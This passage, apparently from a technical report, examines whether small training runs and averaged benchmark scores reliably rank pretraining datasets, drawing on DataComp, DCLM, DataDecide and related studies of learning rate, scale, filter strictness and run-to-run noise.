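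Li and colleagues also changed the architecture. One variant used the activation function from Google's Gemma and its way of normalising values inside the network. The other was based on Mamba, which replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism with a running summary of the text so far. Datasets that scored well with the standard model also scored well with both variants.

DataComp's checks compared seven filtering baselines at medium scale. Gadre and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With n datasets and d the change in each dataset's rank, Spearman's version is

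ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Doubling the batch size swapped two neighbouring filters in the ImageNet ranking of seven, giving a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 − 12/336) with the original ranking. The two filters were only 0.4 points apart. The larger batch also cut the top filter's lead over the runner-up from 2.4 points to 0.5.

Replacing the Vision Transformer with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that needs similar compute, did not change how the datasets ranked on ImageNet. When they were ranked by average score over 38 tests, the rank correlation between the two architectures was 0.87. There, a filter copied from LAION-2B rose from fifth place to third, going from 2.0 points behind one alternative to 0.2 points ahead of it.

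DataComp-1B, the dataset made with the organisers' best filter, also worked well for training image encoders smaller than the one used at its scale. A ViT-B/32 model trained on it reached 69.2% on ImageNet, compared with 66.6% for one trained on LAION-2B, even though the LAION-2B model processed 34 billion samples and the DataComp-1B model only 13 billion.

The rankings changed far more when Gadre and colleagues trained some baselines for ten times the usual number of steps on the same pools.

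| Scale and filter | ImageNet, standard steps | ImageNet, ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no filter | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| Small, top 30% by CLIP score (L/14) | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Medium, no filter | 17.6% | 37.0% |
| Medium, English captions of sufficient length, with size limits on images | 22.6% | 31.7% |
| Medium, top 30% by CLIP score (B/32) | 28.5% | 43.6% |

With ten times the training steps, the unfiltered pool overtook the CLIP-score filter at small scale, and the rule-based filter went from 5.0 points ahead of no filtering to 5.3 points behind at medium scale. DataComp states in its main text that changing the number of steps barely affects the order of the filtering methods, but in an appendix caption it says that the order of some methods "changes quite drastically". The likely reason is repetition, since the longer medium-scale run makes ten passes over the unfiltered pool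 but 43 over the rule-based selection. The experiment changed the balance between data and compute as well as the recipe, and it suggests that the benchmark's rankings may not hold for much longer training runs.

### A reversal from a small change in learning rate

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to using identical settings for every dataset. In a typical AI company, one team chooses the data and another then tunes the training to suit them. The best dataset for that company is the one that does best *after* tuning. A fixed-recipe benchmark looks for the dataset D with the lowest loss under a single group of settings λ₀:

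minimise over D: loss(D, λ₀)

Wang and colleagues propose instead

minimise over D: [ minimum over λ of loss(D, λ) ]

where λ ranges over all the settings that the developer can afford to try. The same objection applies to *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of models trained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, which also uses one configuration for every dataset.

Wang and colleagues' main example compares DCLM-Baseline with a variant that limits repeated phrases within a document more strictly. The original filter removes a document if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. The variant lowers this limit to 8% and tightens five similar ones. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each dataset at two similar learning rates, with three runs per combination. At the lower rate, DCLM-Baseline had lower loss on held-out text and a higher average score on five benchmarks.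 At the slightly higher rate, the stricter variant did better on both. They suggest that the more repetitive dataset favours smaller learning rates.

In another example, they mixed text that an automatic quality score rated highly with text it rated poorly. At a learning rate of 0.003, a 70:30 mix looked best. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of a 50:50 mix, and learning rates below 0.001 ranked the mixes correctly. DCLM fixes the rate at 0.003 for its three smaller scales, but that rate may not have the same effect there, because OpenLM's architecture includes extra normalisation for stability. In DCLM's test, C4 and DCLM-Baseline had higher CORE scores at 0.003 than at 0.0003 or 0.03, though RedPajama did slightly better at 0.03.

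### Why the order can flip

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single step of training. The model has parameters θ, and the step moves them by −η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the training data rises fastest. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in the loss on held-out text, ℓ_val:

Δℓ_val ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b

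a = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ

b = ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss. The number *a* measures alignment, or how far a step that helps on the training data also helps on the held-out text. The number *b* measures how sharply the held-out loss curves along that step, and so how much a large step overshoots. Alignment is multiplied by η and curvature by η², so alignment decides the order at small learning rates and curvature can overturn it at larger ones. For two datasets, the order flips at

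η* = 2(a₁ − a₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

provided that this is positive. Invented numbers make it concrete. Let dataset A have a = 1.0 and b = 10, and dataset B have a = 0.9 and b = 6.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.0180 | −0.0168 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0375 | tie |
| 0.08 | −0.0480 | −0.0528 | B |

The closer the two alignments are, the lower the learning rate at which the order flips. If the alignments differ a lot, the order flips only at a learning rate so high that nobody would use it, unless the curvatures also differ a lot.

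### Ranking datasets with a very small learning rate

Tuning the recipe separately for each entry would be the direct solution, but it takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues tuned their larger models over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decays, or 72 combinations per dataset. They gave every dataset the same amount of tuning, so uneven tuning could not confound the comparison. Searching 72 combinations at DCLM's 7B-1x scale would take about 266,000 H100 hours for each entry.

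Their cheaper proposal is to train small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times below the usual one, roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and rank the datasets by the resulting loss. The models train too slowly to be useful in themselves. From the one-step analysis, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how large the rate may be:

η ≤ Δa / [λ_max (G² + σ²/B)]

Here Δa is the smallest difference in alignment between any two of the datasets, λ_max is the largest curvature, G is the largest gradient, σ² is the noise in the gradient and B is the batch size. The limit shrinks as Δa shrinks, so the two datasets closest in alignment determine how small the learning rate must be.

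The one-step analysis explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't justify the remedy. In the invented example, the best learning rate for each dataset is a/b, which changes the loss by −a²/(2b), or −0.050 for A and −0.0675 for B. B is therefore better after tuning, yet A ranks first at a very small learning rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the remedy works for wide random-feature models, which are simple two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns, under certain assumptions about the data. Real language models are far more complicated, so the case for using the remedy on them rests mainly on experiments.

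Wang and colleagues used 23 datasets. Ten were different mixtures of the Pile, a collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. Three were the filtered web datasets C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline. Six mixed text with high and low quality scores, and four were versions of DCLM-Baseline with stricter limits on repetition. They ranked the datasets by small models' loss on held-out text from the Pile, then compared this ranking with the one from larger, tuned models.

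| Small model | Larger, tuned model | Small model's learning rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small or OPT-125M | GPT2-Large | 3 × 10⁻⁴ (standard) | below 0.75 |
| Pythia-70M | GPT2-Large | 10⁻³ (standard) | below 0.75 |
| Any of the three | GPT2-Large | below 10⁻⁴ | above 0.92 |
| GPT2-Small | Pythia-1B | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | above 0.95 |

The last row has two rates because the paper gives 10⁻⁵ in the text and 10⁻⁶ in a figure caption for the same pair of models. Both are within the recommended range, so the conclusion stands, but anyone repeating the experiment should try both. With 23 datasets, a typical dataset is about five places from its correct rank when the correlation is 0.75, and about two places when it is 0.95.

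At small learning rates, correlations also stayed above 0.90 across batch sizes from 32 to 256 and weight decays from 0.001 to 1. For Pythia-70M, the ranking was reliable after about a quarter of the training steps, so the method would need little compute.

Direct measurements support the alignment explanation. Wang and colleagues summed the alignment over the first 2,000 steps and found a correlation of about 0.88 with the larger model's tuned loss, even at learning rates where the small model's own loss predicted that loss poorly.

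But alignment with the Pile's held-out text partly measures resemblance to the Pile, and ten of the 23 datasets were made from it. The method also improved the rankings on most of the five benchmarks, so resemblance doesn't fully explain the results. All the experiments used a single pass over the data and tuned models of at most about a billion parameters. They don't cover training on repeated image-text pairs, as in DataComp.

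### Whether the results conflict

Li and colleagues varied the learning rate over a hundredfold range and saw no change in order on CORE, while Wang and colleagues reversed an order with a slight adjustment. The results differ mostly because Li and colleagues compared less similar datasets. C4, RedPajama and DCLM-Baseline come from separate pipelines and are 2.0 and 4.5 points apart at the default setting. Wang and colleagues' two datasets differ only in six limits on repeated phrases. Closely scored datasets also changed order in the benchmarks' own tests. C4 passed RedPajama on the broader average, where they were nearly tied, and doubling DataComp's batch size swapped two filters that were 0.4 points apart.

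Near-ties don't explain everything, though. Switching to ConvNeXt erased a 2.0-point gap, and training for ten times as long reversed a 5-point one. In the test with 23 datasets, choosing a dataset by a small model at the standard learning rate could raise the larger model's loss by more than 0.25. That is too large to count as a near-tie, since the best and worst of the six quality mixes differed by only a little over 0.2 after tuning. But the comparison changes the model's size as well as its tuning, so the recipe may not account for all of the increase. The low correlations are also hard to interpret, because most of the 23 datasets belong to families of close variants, and changes of order within a family lower the correlation without doing much harm.

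A lead of several points on a DCLM leaderboard is therefore decent evidence of better data, at least for developers whose training length is similar, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is not. Competitors could check close results by repeating them at two or three learning rates and treating any pair that swaps places as tied. Each extra run takes only 26 H100 hours at DCLM's smallest scale.

Hazard filters are likely to produce many such ties. Two filters that each remove a few per cent of the same pool leave almost identical datasets, so which one ranks higher on general ability could easily depend on the learning rate. The filters could differ much more in their effects on dangerous knowledge, but the standard scores in DataComp and DCLM are not designed to measure that.

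## Compute scales and whether small runs predict large ones

Testing ten filters at DCLM's 7B-1x scale takes about 37,000 H100 hours. Testing all ten at the smallest scale and retraining the best two at 7B-1x takes about 7,700 hours. The second plan works only if the small runs identify the right two. The evidence suggests that small runs usually identify good datasets but don't reliably identify the best one.

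### What each scale costs

Each of DataComp's four scales has ten times as many samples as the one below it.

| DataComp scale | Image encoder | Pool size and samples seen | Training compute (multiply-accumulates) | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ViT-B/32 | 12.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 |
| Medium | ViT-B/32 | 128 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 40 |
| Large | ViT-B/16 | 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | about 1,000 |
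| Xlarge | ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | about 41,500 |

Gadre and colleagues report 4 hours for a small run and 81 hours on 512 processors for an xlarge one. The hours for medium and large are estimates from the operation counts. Small and medium use the same image encoder, so they differ only in the amount of data and training. Above medium, the encoder also takes more compute to run, and total compute rises 27-fold from medium to large and 42-fold from large to xlarge.

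DCLM has five scales.

| DCLM scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Pool size (tokens) | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 |
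| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 |

The "1x" or "2x" in each name is the *Chinchilla multiplier*. Since compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the same budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 research on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, put the best balance at around 20 tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues therefore set

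training tokens = 20 × parameters × multiplier

The 400M-1x scale trains a model with 412 million parameters on 20 × 412 million, or 8.2 billion, tokens. This takes 6 × 412 million × 8.2 billion = 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. With a multiplier of 1, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations, so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute.

DataComp's largest scale takes about 11,600 times the compute of its smallest, compared with about 560 times in DCLM. In DCLM's units, DataComp's xlarge scale falls between 3B-1x and 7B-1x, while its small scale uses about a hundredth of the compute of 400M-1x.

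### How far the scales agree

Gadre and colleagues ranked their filtering baselines at three scales and measured the rank correlation between each pair.

| Ranking by | Small and medium | Small and large | Medium and large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.895 | 0.811 | 0.847 |
| Average over 38 tests | 0.854 | 0.708 | 0.876 |

These figures probably overstate how well small runs predict large ones, because the baselines include some very poor datasets, such as a random 1% of the pool, that rank last or nearly last at every scale. Competitors need small runs to distinguish between several good filters, which is harder.

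The table leaves out xlarge, where the organisers trained only a few models. Six of their datasets have results at both large and xlarge, and they rank in the same order on ImageNet at both scales, including a tie for second place. But the gaps shrank, with the best filter's lead over no filtering falling from 17.2 points at large to 6.9 at xlarge.

For DCLM, Li and colleagues compared ten methods of building a dataset at 7B-1x with the same ten at smaller scales.

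| Smaller scale | Pearson correlation with 7B-1x | Cost as a share of a 7B-1x run |
|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 0.838 | 0.7% |
| 1B-1x | 0.956 | 6.5% |
| 3B-1x | 0.982 | 20% |

They describe this as high rank correlation, but Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Two datasets with similar scores can swap ranks with little effect on the coefficient. Ten methods is also a small sample. If they were a random draw from all possible methods, the usual 95% interval around 0.838 would run from about 0.44 to 0.96.

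DCLM's results include one such swap. RedPajama leads RefinedWeb at 1B-1x, with a CORE score of 25.7 to 25.1, but RefinedWeb leads at 7B-1x, by 36.9 to 35.3. Model size may not be the only reason, because the organisers ran this 7B comparison at a lower learning rate.

### A filter that fails at the smallest scale

DataComp's winning baseline combines two filters. One groups the pool's images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors and keeps the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images. The other keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. About 11% of pairs in the pool pass both. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for this combination and some alternatives. The CLIP scores come from the ViT-L/14 model.

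| Filter | Small | Medium | Large | Xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 72.3% |
| Random 10% | 1.0% | 10.7% | 42.6% | – |
| Top 10% by CLIP score | 2.1% | 19.8% | 52.8% | – |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| Image clusters and top 30% by CLIP score | 3.9% | 29.7% | 63.1% | 79.2% |

The combined filter that produced DataComp-1B is the best of the organisers' main baselines at the three larger scales but comes fourth of seven at small scale, so a competitor who tested only at small scale would have discarded it. Similarly, keeping the top 10% by CLIP score does worse than no filtering at small scale but better at medium and large.

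Strict filters cause repetition, but the number of passes can't be the full explanation. The combined filter keeps the same share of the pool at every scale, so the model always makes about nine passes over the data. The number of distinct pairs does change, from 1.4 million at small scale to 1.4 billion at xlarge. Training on a random tenth of the pool reduces accuracy by 60% at small scale, 39% at medium and 7% at large, so a strict filter has to offset the largest loss at small scale.

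### How strict a filter should be

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied the same trade-off by varying the length of training on a fixed pool. They used DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs and trained for 32 million to 640 million samples. One of their filters copied the rules behind the LAION datasets and kept about a tenth of the pool. At DataComp's standard 128 million samples, training on the filtered data beat training on the unfiltered pool by 7.5 points on an average of 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each surviving pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

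They explain this with a formula for the model's error y after training on n fresh samples:

y = a·nᵇ + d

Here d is the error that would remain after unlimited training, a is a constant, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data are. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. Repetition weakens b. On pass k + 1 through the same data, its value is

bₖ₊₁ = b × (½)^(k/τ)

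where τ is a half-life, the number of further passes after which the data are half as useful.

To estimate these numbers, Goyal and colleagues ranked the pool with T-MARS, which masks any text in an image before computing its CLIP score, so that an image can't score well just because it contains the words of its caption. They divided the top 40% into four equal buckets and trained separate models on each for up to ten passes. For ImageNet, b was −0.18 in the best bucket and −0.10 in the fourth. After four passes, the best bucket was less useful than fresh data from the fourth. For example, a hypothetical half-life of four passes would weaken the best bucket's b from −0.18 to −0.09 by the fifth pass, making it weaker than the fourth bucket's initial −0.10.

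They fitted the curves without training on combinations of buckets, then used them to predict how combinations would perform and checked the predictions against real runs. The best share of the data to keep rose with the length of training.

| Samples seen | Best share of the 128-million-pair pool | Passes over the selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% | up to 8 |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% | 4 to 14 |
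| 350 to 640 million | Top 30% | 9 to 17 |

The cut-offs depend on how the filter ranks the data. With plain CLIP scores, Gadre and colleagues got their best medium-scale ImageNet result from the top 30%, although from the table we would expect 20% for a run of that length.

The size of the pool matters too. CLIP compares images with one another's captions, so n pairs give about n² comparisons. Goyal and colleagues derive from this a half-life that grows in proportion to the pool. This fits DataComp's exception, where nine passes harm a small dataset much more than a large one. Goyal and colleagues caution that their estimates may not carry over to a pool a hundred times larger.

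DataComp's tenfold training runs allow a fairly direct check because they use the medium pool but train for 1.28 billion samples, the standard number for the large pool. The looser filter keeps the top 30% by CLIP score, using a smaller model, ViT-B/32.

| Pool | Combined filter: passes | Combined filter: ImageNet | Looser filter: passes | Looser filter: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 91 | 40.5% | 33 | 43.6% |
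| Large | 9 | 63.1% | 3.3 | 57.8% |

The combined filter scores 3.1 points lower on the medium pool and 5.3 points higher on the large one. (The large scale also uses a more detailed image encoder, so only comparisons within a row hold the encoder fixed.) Looser filters should therefore do better when training runs much longer on the same pool.

For DCLM, repetition could become a problem only outside the competition. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about four passes over DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion. A developer training on that many tokens might prefer a less strict filter than the one that wins at DCLM's scales.

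### DataDecide: picking the better of two datasets

*DataDecide*, led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, measures how often a small experiment leads a developer to the wrong choice, which correlations don't directly show. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. Some were well-known datasets such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Others were variants, such as Dolma without its code or its Reddit posts, DCLM-Baseline with stricter quality filters, and blends of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma. With three random seeds for each combination, the team trained 1,050 models using about 820,000 H100 hours, enough for about 220 runs at DCLM's 7B-1x scale.

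Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio, because developers now often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use. The team tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair of corpora, the correct winner was the one with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters, over three full runs. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs for which a small experiment picks that winner:

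decision accuracy = pairs called correctly / all pairs

Ranking the 25 corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs (about 240 of 300) in the same order as the full-size runs, using roughly 2% of the compute. Guessing would get 50% right. Some of the errors must involve near-ties, since scores from repeated runs at the largest size could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. The learning-rate reversals that Wang and colleagues found could also affect close pairs here.

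Each tenfold increase in compute raised the share of correct decisions by a roughly constant number of percentage points. A partly trained larger model predicted about as well as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same compute, so developers can compare datasets by stopping larger runs early instead of training smaller models to completion.

The average over ten tasks hides large differences between them.

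| Task | What the model must do | How well small runs predict the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Answer school science questions | Consistently, even with about 100,000 times less compute |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | Well, at low cost |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a passage | Well, but only with much more compute |
| SocialIQA | Reason about everyday social situations | Poorly at every size |
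| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | Barely better than guessing until the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves |

A task is predictable when repeated runs on the same corpus give similar scores and different corpora give different ones. MMLU is predictable mainly because its scores vary little between repeated runs, and ARC Easy mainly because its scores differ widely between corpora.

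Changing the measurement can improve both properties. Accuracy records only whether the correct answer gets the highest probability, so a small model can improve considerably without its accuracy changing. *DataDecide* also measures the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Scoring the small models this way correctly predicted which larger model would have higher *accuracy* for more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. This took only 0.01% of the full compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. Small models' accuracy had been nearly useless for predicting results on the programming tests. The new measure did not improve predictions on two mathematics tests, and for several tasks accuracy became the better predictor again once the small runs approached full size.

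A small model may score no better than chance on hard virology questions, but the probabilities it assigns to the correct answers could still reveal a difference between two hazard filters. *DataDecide* did not test hazardous knowledge, so someone would have to check whether such differences predict differences between larger models before relying on them.

### Whether fitting a curve helps

A ranking from one model size can't anticipate a crossover, where one corpus does better in small models and another in large ones. Fitting a *scaling law* could in principle solve this. The developer trains several small models on each corpus, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the target size. *DataDecide*'s standard version has two steps. It predicts the model's loss L from the compute C, and then its accuracy from the loss:

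L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The letters other than C and L are constants fitted separately for each corpus and task. The team tried eight versions with different numbers of constants and different ways of using partly trained models. None gave better decisions for the compute it used than ranking the corpora with a single small model.

The measured trends crossed often, though random variation accounts for some of the crossings, so a lack of crossovers probably doesn't explain why scaling laws failed to beat single runs. A likelier reason is that extending a curve magnifies errors in the points used to fit it. The standard version's predictions of the larger models' accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average, and the best version's by 2.6. Errors of that size can easily misrank two similar corpora, unless both predictions miss in the same direction. Fitting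 a scaling law also requires training several models per corpus, and a developer could use the same compute to train one larger model. Better curve-fitting methods may still predict better than single runs, and the team released its models partly so that others could test such methods.

### Larger models

*DataDecide*'s target models have only 1 billion parameters, and it covers a single ratio of tokens to parameters. DCLM's comparisons reach 7 billion parameters, where Li and colleagues ran out of compute. They also say they could not properly explore how much scores vary between repeated runs. Their longest run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, shows that DCLM-Baseline still works well with much more training. It doesn't show that the dataset would keep its rank, because they did not train models on rival datasets for as long.

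A newer test comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example instructions and answers. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an automated search for the best subset of a fixed data pool, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score candidate subsets. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven of the selected subsets.

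| Subset | Score (rank) at 1.5 billion | Score (rank) at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 (2) | 51.92 (1) |
| 2 | 42.23 (1) | 51.90 (2) |
| 3 | 36.29 (4) | 51.76 (3) |
| 4 | 34.79 (5) | 50.33 (4) |
| 5 | 39.06 (3) | 49.22 (5) |
| 6 | 25.74 (7) | 44.54 (6) |
| 7 | 25.90 (6) | 39.47 (7) |

Results from the smaller model ordered 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, or 81%, close to *DataDecide*'s figure for pretraining. The two subsets that scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters were almost tied for first at 7 billion, and the two that scored lowest stayed at the bottom. The smaller model was less reliable for the subsets in between. Subset 3 was nearly six points behind the leader at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.16 behind at 7 billion, while subset 5 fell from third to fifth. Fine-tuning starts from a model that is already pretrained, so these results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

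## Turning a trained model into a score for a dataset

DataComp and DCLM test each trained model on dozens of tasks and average the results to give each dataset one score for the leaderboard. The averages can hide large differences on single tasks, and small differences between averages may be due to chance.

### DataComp's average

DataComp's main score is the equally weighted average of 38 zero-shot tests, each scored with its usual measure. In most of them, the model sorts images into categories, with subjects ranging from satellite photographs to tissue samples that may contain cancer. ImageNet is one of the 38, and six more test object recognition under harder conditions, for example from sketches. In the three retrieval tests, the model has to match images with texts. Gadre and colleagues also tried a common alternative to zero-shot testing, training a simple linear classifier on the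 model's image vectors for each test. The two methods had a rank correlation above 0.99, so very little is lost by using the zero-shot tests, which take less compute.

The average makes no correction for guessing. A model that guesses gets 0.1% right on ImageNet's 1,000 categories but 50% on a test with two categories. Training on the unfiltered small pool gave 2.5% on ImageNet and an average of 13.2%, part of which guessing alone would produce. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the guessing level is the same for every training dataset, but it makes the average hard to interpret on its own.

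### DCLM's three numbers

Li and colleagues report three numbers for each dataset:

- accuracy on MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt
- CORE, an average over 22 tasks
- EXTENDED, an average over all 53 tasks, including MMLU and the 22 in CORE

For CORE and EXTENDED, they first rescale the accuracy on each task:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a four-choice test, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. Guessing scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than guessing scores below 0.

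The rescaling also changes how much each task counts. Subtracting chance lowers every dataset's score by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking, but the division can. One more point of accuracy adds 1 point to the rescaled score on an open-ended task, 1.33 on a four-choice test and 2 on a two-choice test such as PIQA, which covers physical common sense. Random error on a two-choice test also doubles.

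All tasks have equal weight, whatever their size. The smallest in CORE has 32 questions and the largest has 20,321. One more correct answer on the smallest task raises CORE by 0.14 points out of 100, about 600 times as much as on the largest. HellaSwag counts twice, once zero-shot and once with ten examples.

Li and colleagues chose the CORE tasks because they give a low-variance signal even for small models. The other 31 tasks include harder material, such as science questions that most non-experts get wrong even with web access. The two averages sometimes produce different rankings. In the organisers' comparison of tools for extracting text from web pages, trafilatura scored higher than resiliparse on CORE (24.5 to 24.1) but lower on EXTENDED (12.5 to 13.4).

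### Scores near the guessing level

DCLM's testing software shows the model an MMLU question with four lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. All of DCLM's 1-billion-parameter models score about 25% this way, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues also tried LightEval, a testing toolkit that compares the probabilities of the whole answers, and 1-billion-parameter models then scored above chance. A likely reason is that small models haven't learned to match an answer to its letter, which only the first method requires.

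Whole-answer scoring has the opposite weakness. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all score between 43% and 44% with it, but between 56% and 62% with letter scoring. It also narrows the gaps between datasets. At the 7B-2x scale, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu score about the same with whole-answer scoring, but DCLM-Baseline leads by almost 10 points with letter scoring. Some of that lead may come from greater familiarity with the exam format rather than greater knowledge.

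A small training run can show little about a dataset on a benchmark where its model scores no better than guessing. The quality filter that added 12.8 points to MMLU accuracy at DCLM's 7B-1x scale would show no clear effect on letter-scored MMLU at 1B-1x. Even 7B models can remain at the guessing level if the recipe is weak. In an early comparison at a low learning rate, one filtered dataset scored 38.7 on CORE and 24.2% on MMLU, while another scored 35.7 on CORE and 27.0% on MMLU. The first dataset's model was still at the guessing level on MMLU, so its lower score there isn't evidence that its data were worse.

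Measures based on probabilities, like the one in *DataDecide*, partly get around this limit. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested another on models trained on the same 25 corpora:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Lower is better. The table gives the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models, with 1-billion-parameter models as the target.

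| Test | Ordinary score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science questions) | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.3% | 95.3% |

The ordinary score already works well for MMLU here, probably because these researchers scored whole answers. For the other benchmarks, the improvements in the last column show that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones, but not that it predicts accuracy, because Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same measure for both sizes of model. Bits per byte also ignores the wrong answers, so a model can improve on it while still giving a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one.

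### Differences that an average conceals

Across Gadre and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the average over all 38 tests. This is partly because ImageNet and six related tests make up almost a fifth of that average. The correlation between ImageNet and other individual tests varied widely and was sometimes negative.

Retrieval shows what this means for a choice between filters. These results are from DataComp's large scale.

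| Filter | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Rules on language, caption length and image size | 51.6% | 48.0% | 45.8% |
| Captions that contain ImageNet category names | 56.1% | 35.2% | 46.6% |
| Image clusters and top 30% by CLIP score | 63.1% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

Compared with no filter, choosing captions by category name raised ImageNet accuracy by 10.2 points and the average by 2.9, but lowered retrieval by 6.7. At the xlarge scale, the combined filter in the last row led on ImageNet and on the average, but a filter copied from LAION-2B did better on retrieval, 62.0% to 60.8%. A developer building an image search engine might reasonably choose the dataset made with the LAION-2B filter, even though it came lower on the leaderboard.

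None of DCLM's 53 tasks requires the model to write a program, though eight of the 31 that EXTENDED adds to CORE are mathematical. CORE's one task with text in many languages only requires the model to name the language. A filter could therefore discard nearly all code and non-English text without much effect on its score. Li and colleagues concede that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, and attribute this to the first version's focus on understanding language. They left other languages for later work.

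A low score can reflect how the test was set up as well as what the data lacked. The organisers' longest-trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% of GSM8K's problems. After further training on instructions and answers, it solved 52.5%, while its CORE score fell by a point. The extra training may have taught it some mathematics, but it probably also taught it how to lay out a solution.

Averages can also hide the loss of a single subject, which matters for hazard filters. If a model fell from 50% to guessing in one of MMLU's 57 equally weighted subjects, its overall accuracy would drop by only about 0.4 points.

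### Variation between repeated runs

Two models trained on the same dataset with the same settings get different scores, because their starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. Li and colleagues could not study this variation properly, but later papers give some idea of its size.

Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) present a small language model that cleans web pages in *ReScraper*. At DCLM's 400M-1x scale, they trained five models on the text it produced and five on text from a rival method, UltraX. The first five had an average CORE score of 15.4, with a standard deviation of 0.39, and the UltraX five averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The lowest score in the first group was higher than the highest in the UltraX group, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

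Most comparisons between datasets use one run for each. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √(0.39² + 0.36²), or about 0.53, so two equally good datasets would score more than a point apart about one time in twenty. In their main comparison, which uses single runs, Yu and colleagues lead their nearest rival at this scale by 0.7 points, and chance could easily produce a lead of that size. Their case is stronger because they also lead by about 1.2 points at each of the next two scales.

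A few unstable tasks can decide which dataset ranks higher. Yu and colleagues also tested the cleaning rules behind two well-known datasets, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. At 400M-1x, FineWeb's rules led by 2.1 points on CORE, and three reading-comprehension tasks accounted for 1.8 of them. At 1B-1x, RefinedWeb's rules led by 2.3 points, 1.5 of which came from the same three tasks. Repetition may explain part of the reversal, since FineWeb's rules leave less text and the longer run repeats it more. Each result comes from a single run, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal is noise.

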